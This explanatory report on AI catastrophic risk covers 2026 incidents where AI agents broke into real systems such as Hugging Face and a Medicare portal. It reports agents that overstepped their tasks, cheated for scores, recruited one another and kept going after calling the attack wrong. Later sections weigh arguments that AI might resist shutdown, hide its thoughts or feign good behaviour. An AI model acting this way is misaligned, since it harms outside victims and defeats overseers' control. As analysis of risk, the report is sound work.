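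Afterwards OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that the models' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with the hindsight of this investigation, so it might do worse on a new kind of incident.

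The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions they had agreed with the company. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a proper inquiry should cover all of these and could take months, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of it. They cannot rule out that it misled them.

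### Three organisations and a Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had instructions to break into fictional companies and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions also told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

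The worst damage was at a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's real data. In another test, the model put a harmful program on a public website, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. In the last test, a model that could not reach its fictional target looked for other targets online and broke into a company's application.

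The three models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in.

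In the Medicare case in Australia, OpenAI had asked an agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. When the agent could not get the figures, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public product, but nobody had asked it to hack anything, even in a simulation.

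OpenAI reported the break-in by emailing a public address for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email a day and a half later. Another week passed before the Prime Minister's office heard of the break-in, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents presented to the Australian parliament.

| Incident | First break-in | Developer discovers it | Developer tells the victim |
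|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | by 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April | 24 July | 27 July, with one still unreached on 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September |

Hugging Face detected its intruder without OpenAI's help, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. The public knows about most of these cases only because the developers looked for them and reported them, so a developer that did neither would have fewer incidents on record.

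More incidents have come to light as people have looked for them. After Anthropic's announcement in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not make an industry pattern. By the time of the hearing in October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents had acted against its intentions, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At least five of the affected websites belonged to Australian governments. Many of these incidents may have been trivial, but it is hard to call them isolated when so many organisations were affected.

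### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Incident records depend on chance and on who is looking, but experimenters can choose the conditions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether a chatbot could help a beginner make a biological weapon, using harmless tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt the tasks with the help of language models or with the internet alone.

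Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it.

The AI may still have had an effect. So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size can reliably detect an effect only if AI more than triples the completion rate, to a little over 20%. A doubling would probably have gone unnoticed, yet it would matter a great deal if it applied to people trying to start an epidemic.

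Success at individual tasks was much more common, so those results are more informative. For example, more than half the participants in both groups managed to grow cells. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely as people without it to succeed at a typical task. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made people anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

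The trial is still good evidence against the most alarming claims about the chatbots of the time. If those chatbots had turned beginners into competent virologists, far more than four people out of 77 would have finished. A journalist could fairly write that AI gave no dramatic help, but writing that "AI does not help amateurs make viruses" would go beyond the evidence.

The participants used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. Whether newer models would help more depends on why the beginners failed. If they misunderstood the instructions or could not work out why a step had gone wrong, a model that gives better advice should help. If they were clumsy or ran out of time, it would help less. The trial also could not measure whether AI makes people more willing to try, or how much it helps someone who already has laboratory skills.

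### Simulated attacks and the developers' own thresholds

Computer attacks are easier to test because researchers can simulate a whole network and repeat an attack many times. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran simulated attacks with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), in 29.2% of runs the model, without being asked, completed an attack through a software supplier on targets outside its assigned task. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

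To complete such an attack, a model has to be able to carry it out and has to attempt it, so a higher success rate could come from greater ability or more frequent attempts. In these tests, the capability and the tendency to overstep a task occurred together far more often in the newer model. The figures don't measure how often the released version of Astra would attack anyone, because it has filters that the tests left out.

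Developers also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserves this level for capabilities that could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm. OpenAI therefore limits the full capability to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

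The findings in biology are less definite. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This does not conflict with the trial, which covered beginners and older models, because Anthropic's concern is people with money and skilled staff using a newer model.

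When a company reports whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is judging its own product by a rule that it wrote and can change. OpenAI had commercial reasons not to place Astra at the highest level, which makes its admission more credible. The same reasons make a finding that a model has *not* crossed a threshold less reassuring, unless outsiders can check it. Neither kind of finding is a probability. "Critical" describes what a model could do, not how likely anyone is to use it that way.

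### From one component to a whole disaster

A disaster usually requires several things to go wrong. For an AI-assisted epidemic, someone has to want to cause one, get past the model's safeguards, succeed in the laboratory and release something that spreads faster than health authorities can contain it. The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the first step, multiplied by the probability of the second if the first happens, and so on. A test can show that one step is possible, but not how likely the others are.

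In the trial with beginners, for example, more than half of the participants could grow cells, but only nine of 153, about one in 17, completed the core sequence. Someone who saw only the cell-growth results would have greatly overestimated how many people completed it.

The danger is just as easy to underestimate, because safeguards can fail together. If three safeguards against a disaster each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. But if one cause can disable all of them, the figure could be close to one in ten. During OpenAI's test, the usual filters were off, the monitoring did not cover the test, and the sealed environment leaked. Two of these failures happened because OpenAI treated an internal test as needing less protection than a public product.

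A record without disasters is also weaker evidence than it seems. By a standard statistical rule, if an event has never happened in a given number of independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number. None of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a catastrophe, so the rate could still be as high as about one in 47,000. At that rate, a billion similar runs would produce more than 20,000 catastrophes. Nobody believes the rate is anywhere near that high, but the reasons for thinking it lower have to come from knowledge of how the systems work and what they can reach, not from the runs alone.

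Even that rule assumes each run is independent, and the runs at Hugging Face were not. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never found the message board. Once a few hundred had found it, they recruited one another. When failures spread like this, a system can run for a long time without serious trouble and then fail hundreds of times in one afternoon.

After these near misses, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests in which its more capable models can use tools, and Anthropic is checking its test environments more strictly. The same accident is therefore less likely to happen again at either company. The incidents are better evidence of what could happen at a company that has taken no such steps, or with a freely available model that anyone can run without safeguards, than of what could happen at these two. OpenAI expects freely available models to reach comparable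 abilities soon.

### Security failures or early signs of lost control

Many people regard the incidents of 2026 as ordinary security failures. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial published in The Korea Times, argues that they resulted more from flaws in oversight and engineering than from mysterious new capabilities, and that companies can correct these flaws with known practices such as better isolation and constant monitoring. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, gives a similar diagnosis, though the firm's experts think the industry still lacks agreed standards.

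A lot of evidence supports this view. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other well-known security gaps, and a correctly configured test would have kept them off the internet. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the Medicare break-in was "not super-sophisticated". Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured suggests that existing safeguards would have prevented most of the harm.

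OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". According to the security news site CyberScoop, the company concluded in its technical report that alignment had failed as much as security had. The harmful intent, if that is the right word, arose inside OpenAI's own systems during a routine test, whereas a conventional security failure lets in an intruder who already wants to do harm. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its computer systems had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. It thinks the training may have rewarded such behaviour.

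OpenAI shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it understood what they were doing, so the attack was not a loss of control in the strict sense. But OpenAI took more than a week to understand, and the attack had already faded by then, partly because many agents had reached the end of their runs. The agents were only pursuing a better test score. The same persistence and coordination could have done much more damage with a more dangerous aim. None of these incidents can show whether a future system would have such an aim, so that question is left to theory.

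The two interpretations are largely compatible, since better isolation would have stopped these agents and their behaviour was also alarming. Supporters of the two views disagree mainly about whether security will keep improving faster than the models do. The Medicare case counts somewhat against the more relaxed view, because an instruction to attack something cannot explain what happened there. It would be stronger evidence if the agent had been running with the full safeguards of a public product. If OpenAI published how many of its 100 or so notifications involved agents with those safeguards on, outsiders could judge much better how well existing protections work.

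Evidence conflicts on whether newer models behave better. Of the three Anthropic models, only the most recent stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about this but warns that three accidents in different circumstances are not a controlled comparison. The British institute compared two OpenAI models in the same simulation, and the newer one carried out unrequested attacks more than four times as often as the older one.

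## Arguments for and against an AI catastrophe

People who fear an AI catastrophe have in mind systems much more capable than the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and with more dangerous aims. Nobody has built such a system yet, so the case for expecting one depends on argument.

The best-known version of that argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about smarter-than-human AI for about two decades. Soares restates its thesis in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), arguing that everyone on Earth will most likely die if anyone builds such an AI with "anything remotely like the current techniques". This leaves open whether a very different technique might be safe and whether anyone will build such an AI at all, though MIRI's *The Problem* (2024)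 says the institute would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

### The loss-of-control argument

The argument for an AI catastrophe starts from the claim that AI can become far more capable than people. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Computers don't have these limits, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and engineers can copy a program as often as they like. So there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level.

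The psychologist Steven Pinker has long objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could keep gaining. A system might be brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at running an army. The best reply comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thinks AI only has to surpass enough human abilities to become very dangerous (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). A system that could hack, persuade and do research better than anyone would be dangerous even if it could not do simple physical tasks.

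The next step in the argument is that such systems will probably have goals their developers did not intend. Engineers train a frontier model by giving it a huge number of tasks and adjusting billions of numbers inside it in whatever direction raises its score, rather than by writing a goal into it. Several different goals can produce the same good scores. A model that learns to program by passing tests might end up aiming to write correct programs, to please whoever is checking, or just to get a passing result. These aims lead to different behavior only when they conflict.

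Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food because the energy in sugar helped them live long enough to have children. Their descendants seek sweetness for its own sake and drink diet cola, even though it contains almost no energy.

Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training chatbots, sees evidence of this problem in today's models. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, which Wiblin (2026) introduces in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This supports the claim that training can instil the wrong goal, though pursuing a high score is still far from trying to rule the world.

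According to the argument, the two are connected because power helps with almost any goal. Suppose a system aims to prove as many theorems as possible. It will prove more if it has more computers and if nobody switches it off or changes its goal. The same conditions would help a system that aims to sell shoes or cure malaria. Specialists call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would have similar reasons to gain power and resist correction. They would not need to hate people to do so. Carlsmith contrasts this resistance with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to stop the people cleaning it up.

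This reasoning applies most strongly to systems that plan far ahead. A program that only aims to finish a translation by noon has little to gain from taking over a data centre. Developers can train models to accept a shutdown, but nobody knows whether that training would hold in a much more capable system that could get away with ignoring it. One reason for doubt is that agents joined the Hugging Face attack after describing it as wrong in their own reasoning.

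Finally, the system needs the means to win. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, addressed this in October 2026 in a TIME essay. According to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026), he thinks four skills would be enough:

- hacking, to take over computers and move between them;
- persuasion, to get people to act on its behalf;
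- concealing its thoughts from people;
- planning and coordination among many agents.

Irving adds that companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these. Yudkowsky has often argued that we can predict an AI would win without knowing exactly how, just as an amateur playing the best chess program can predict losing without knowing which moves it will make. The comparison has a weakness, because a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, while an AI would start without an army, a factory or a power station of its own. Many critics therefore focus on how it would overcome that disadvantage.

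If an AI did win, it might kill people without targeting them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that very capable systems would rearrange the world for their own strange purposes and "we die as a side effect", much as people building a dam drown the ants in the valley.

In his essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50% and says he is not claiming precision. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language report on his comments to the Express, he had earlier given a range of 10% to 90% and took the middle because he could not narrow it. So his figure mostly reflects how unsettled he thinks the arguments are. It also depends on the range he started from, since the same method applied to a range of 1% to 50% would give about 25%.

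### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI system tried to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. People can strike, emigrate, refuse an order or shop elsewhere, and these options protect them even where elections do not.

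If AI does most of the work, this protection weakens. A government that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies loses little when its citizens stop working. Kulveit and his colleagues compare this with states that get most of their revenue from oil, whose rulers can often ignore their people. Each step towards relying on AI can look sensible. For example, a bank whose software approves loans in seconds takes customers from a bank that waits for a loan officer, so the second bank buys the software too. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, while AI-made media influence what voters want. Eventually, people might still have votes and shares but be unable to change anything with them.

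One objection is that people would own the machines and could tell them to protect human interests. Pensioners do no paid work, yet they still have a legal claim on what others produce. The reply is that owners who slow their machines down to consult anyone would lose out to competitors, and that a legal claim has value only while those who enforce the law have a reason to honour it.

The paper is convincing about why people would lose bargaining power, but less so about why nobody would reverse the trend in time, since the losers would include most voters and eventually many of the rich. Extinction would require further steps, such as AI-run industries gradually using up the land and energy people need.

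### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith broke the loss-of-control argument into six premises so that people could see where they disagreed. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best people at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
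| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than attractive-looking systems that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

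Carlsmith gave only a 40% probability to the premise that safe systems would be difficult to build, partly because a system has to be safe only in the situations it actually encounters. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems and fear of lawsuits to make companies cautious. On the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion is roughly the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the disempowerment of humanity. But he thought a world where things had already gone so wrong would be in a dire position.

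The 5% covers only this one route. It leaves out gradual disempowerment, and also people who use obedient AI to seize power.

Carlsmith has since become more worried. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, without saying which premises had changed. In late 2025 he left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains the move and gives a "double-digit" probability, this time without a date, that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's entire future. He also wrote that no developer had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that existing plans relied on the problem turning out to be easy or on less capable AI systems solving it in time.

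The total depends much more on some premises than on others. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so a reader might raise the first two premises to 95% each, but that would only raise the result from 5% to 9%. Changing the two premises at 40% could have a larger effect. With the other premises at their original values, setting both to 80% would give about 21%, and setting both to 20% would give 1.3%. No data rules out either pair, yet one result is sixteen times the other. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

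### Too many steps or too few

Some critics think this method makes the danger look smaller than it is. People hesitate to give any claim a probability above 90%, even when they are almost sure of it. Multiplying three steps at 90% gives 73%, six gives 53%, and ten gives 35%, so splitting the same argument into more steps lowers the final probability.

It is also hard to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, that would suggest slow governments, reckless companies and poor safety methods, so the next failure would be more likely than it seems today. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems. He adds that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

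Soares made this case when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. He assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to three broad steps, which gives about a 77% chance of catastrophe. He thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires a long series of things to go right.

Carlsmith also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This suggests that the number of steps was not the main reason for his low estimate, though he admits he had got used to thinking in six steps. Soares reached a much higher estimate mainly because he was far more pessimistic about each step.

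The opposite objection is that short chains hide conditions that ought to lower the estimate. For the single step "AI systems disempower humanity" to happen, the systems would have to escape notice, gather resources, work together, overcome any AI that people used in their defence, and keep the electricity on. Earlier steps have conditions too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as claims to check against evidence, includes the precondition that some systems know they are AI and whether they are still in training. Someone who considers such conditions one at a time may well arrive at a lower figure than Soares did.

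Neither objection shows which number is right. Readers can at least check for consistency by estimating the chance of survival separately, using a separate list of steps. If the estimates for catastrophe and survival do not add up to 100%, at least one is wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather not use such probability estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they argue that the estimates give vague intuitions a false precision, because no tested model or method produces them. They say a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain why, and that a guess is not an adequate explanation. This is a good reason not to quote Carlsmith's 5% as if a tested model had produced it. It is a weaker objection to his list of premises, because a reader can examine each one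 without relying on the numbers. Carlsmith himself calls his estimates unstable and says he offers them mainly to help people disagree productively.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. It takes time to invent a method, build products with it and get people to use them, and the last step usually takes longest. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals, courts and railways have good reasons to adopt AI even more slowly.

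On this view, people will have time to notice and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, which depends on what people let it control. An operator can restrict a system's access, monitor it, and require a person to approve its most important actions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system with badly mistaken goals would get far. If it took instructions absurdly literally, they argue, it would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a big one.

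The best reply is that a capable system might do the small jobs well because people were watching. Carlsmith notes that a system with long-term goals could have reason to behave well for years after its release, until it no longer expected anyone to be able to stop it. A trial period would not catch such a system unless the examiners could tell that it was pretending.

AI may also spread faster than electricity did. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that once AI can do 90% of office-type jobs, it will actually be doing half of them in less than ten years, and a 25% chance that this will take less than three. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most workplaces, and he thinks AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure.

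A more serious problem for the normal-technology view is that the most dangerous systems may not need to be widely used to cause harm. Slow adoption by cautious institutions such as hospitals does not protect against a system inside its developer's own data centre, where AI increasingly helps to build the next AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, and no outside regulator had to approve the test they were part of.

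Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about how societies react to visible failures is stronger. Carlsmith, who is much more worried than they are, agrees that alarming incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have largely avoided human cloning. But such corrections take time, and very fast improvement in AI would leave less of it.

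### The physical means of killing everyone

Other sceptics ask how a computer program would kill eight billion people. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (2026), a commentary by a professor in Sydney, mocks a well-known thought experiment in which an AI turns the planet into paperclips. He writes that even a superintelligent AI would need planning permission for its factories, and that neighbours would take it to court. He argues that the story wrongly equates intelligence with power, since even very clever people face many obstacles they can't overcome.

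A system that could hack and persuade might get around many obstacles, including courts, which can only block plans they know about. Other obstacles are physical. Concrete takes time to set and a new chip factory takes years to build, however clever the system is.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. It found that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and so would almost any disease. Even one that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive. Changing the climate looked more dangerous in principle, because some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same amount of carbon dioxide. But making enough of them would take a huge industrial effort that people might notice.

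The RAND team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that as its goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running after people were gone. The team could not describe a scenario in which AI would definitely cause extinction, but they could not rule one out.

This is good evidence that extinction would not be quick or easy, but weaker evidence against permanent disempowerment. A system that had already taken over would also have no need to hurry. It could spend decades killing any survivors, or ignore them while its industries made the planet uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares have the second possibility in mind, which does not require the system to have extinction as a goal.

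They would also reply that three researchers' failure to find a method does not show that a far more capable mind would fail. The CNA commentary calls this kind of reply an "annoying catch-22", because no sceptic could ever answer it. Unknown methods deserve some probability, since people in 1900 would not have listed nuclear weapons among possible threats. But an appeal to unknown methods cannot justify the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

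### Whether the argument is out of date

People were arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe long before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky was making the argument in the 2000s, and the paperclip story, which also predates ChatGPT, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many people then imagined an AI that pursued a precisely written goal with no common sense. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and usually understand what people mean. Critics therefore accuse the worried side of keeping its conclusion even though the evidence has changed.

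Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, goes further in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, calling extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people believe in mainly because of films. He thinks it is about as worrying as aliens landing tomorrow. He holds this view even though he has argued that AI may already have reached something like general human ability.

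An idea that comes from fiction can still be true, as Jules Verne's stories about travelling to the Moon show. Mounk mentions that models trained on stories about murderous machines might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave.

The charge that nobody revised the argument is only partly fair. Carlsmith deliberately avoids the old picture of a machine that maximises a formula, and he tries to answer objections from the era of machine learning. Christiano bases his case on how recent models behave. He thinks the Hugging Face attack went almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. Those are large exceptions, but he has named what was missing, so others can look for it.

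*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts many of the same events in its review of the first year since the book appeared. The incidents support the book's claim that developers cannot fully control what training produces, but they do not show that the resulting goals would be lethal, which is the more important claim.

Critics are right that the old worry about an advanced AI misunderstanding a request for paperclips has become less convincing, and few people now expect that to happen. The remaining worry is that an AI could understand what people want and still pursue something else. This is harder to test, because a model's misbehavior seems to confirm the theory, and a model that behaves well might be pretending. The people who make this argument therefore need to say in advance what would change their minds.

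### What would change each side's mind

Carlsmith's premises help show where people disagree. When a group of superforecasters worked through them, they differed most from Carlsmith on what would happen after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that this would escalate to the disempowerment of humanity, while the superforecasters gave 5% and mostly expected people to regain control. Soares disagrees with Carlsmith about an earlier premise, because he thinks AI systems will almost certainly end up with the wrong goals.

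The researcher Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over a military contract, thinks work on making AI do what people intend is going better than expected. He still puts his p(doom) at 25%, according to Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about an AI catastrophe and 11 who were worried about one. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how they spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. By the end, they disagreed almost as much as they had at the start. One of the most useful questions they found was whether, by 2030, independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even knowing the answer would have resolved only a small part of their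 disagreement.

Other observations could change people's minds more. If researchers learned to identify a model's goals from its inner workings and use them to correctly predict its behaviour in new situations, Soares would have much less reason to expect models to have the wrong goals. If the latest fix instead failed with each new generation of models, the sceptics would have to take the problem more seriously.

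Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree about whether society will correct its mistakes with AI, and the response to the next big incident would be some evidence on that question. Suppose an AI system shut down a country's payment network for a week. Government limits that companies obeyed would support the superforecasters' view, while a return to the old pace within a few months would support Carlsmith's.

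The main warning sign for extinction in particular would be machines that can keep running without human workers. As long as people run the mines, power stations and chip factories, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running too. A fully automated supply chain would remove that obstacle, but it would be hard to build in secret.

Christiano thinks a swarm of AI agents might try to overthrow a government as early as next year, so another year without a disaster would be slight evidence against his view. It would be almost no evidence against the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, because they are warning about a machine that nobody has built yet.

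## Expert surveys and forecasts of catastrophe

Carlsmith calculated his figure by multiplying his own probability estimates for six premises. Most other published figures come from asking many people one question, and the answers range from about one in a thousand to one in five. Much of that range comes from differences in what was asked and who answered.

### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them took part in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Each person saw only some of the questions. For the one journalists quote most, AI Impacts asked 1,321 people for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent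 and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

A small example can reproduce the gap between those two numbers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, but the one very high answer raises the mean to 21%. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean makes more sense for someone who has no idea which of the five is right and wants to weight them equally. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% a mean, though the real mean was three times as high.

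Grace and her colleagues also tried two other wordings on smaller groups. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. Asking about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI raised it to 10%. The increase is odd because losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, and part of a risk can't be larger than the whole. Different people answered each version, but the groups were large, so the most likely explanation is that naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

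AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the paper, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about 10% of the recipients replied. On the general question, the median answer was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

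The median doubled, but opinion probably moved much less. People like to answer in round numbers, and few write 7% or 8%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their minds. The mean rose by only two points. The share of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in the later survey.

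Only 10% of the researchers invited to take part replied, and they might be unusually worried or unusually interested in the subject. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The 51% who put the danger at 10% or more amount to about 760 people who publish at the field's main conferences. So even if every researcher who didn't reply thought there was no danger, more than a few eccentrics are worried, but the survey can't establish what most researchers think. People at the companies that build frontier models are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at these conferences.

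The answers also varied widely, with a quarter at 1% or lower and a quarter at 25% or higher. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts but that this field "can't agree on anything". Researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10% also may not think about it much. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, mentioned in Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question.

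### A tournament and two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave people much more time. From June to October, 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on various dangers, made forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Those who succeeded earned money. The median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The groups differed most about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

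Few people changed their minds, but the conditions for persuasion were poor, so this may not mean that the arguments on both sides had failed. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten most of his reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The institute's 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worried participants ended in much the same way. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's final estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'.

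The organisers chose these people because they disagreed. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers found the worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The 20% and 0.12% figures therefore don't represent the views of experts and forecasters in general, though people sometimes quote them that way.

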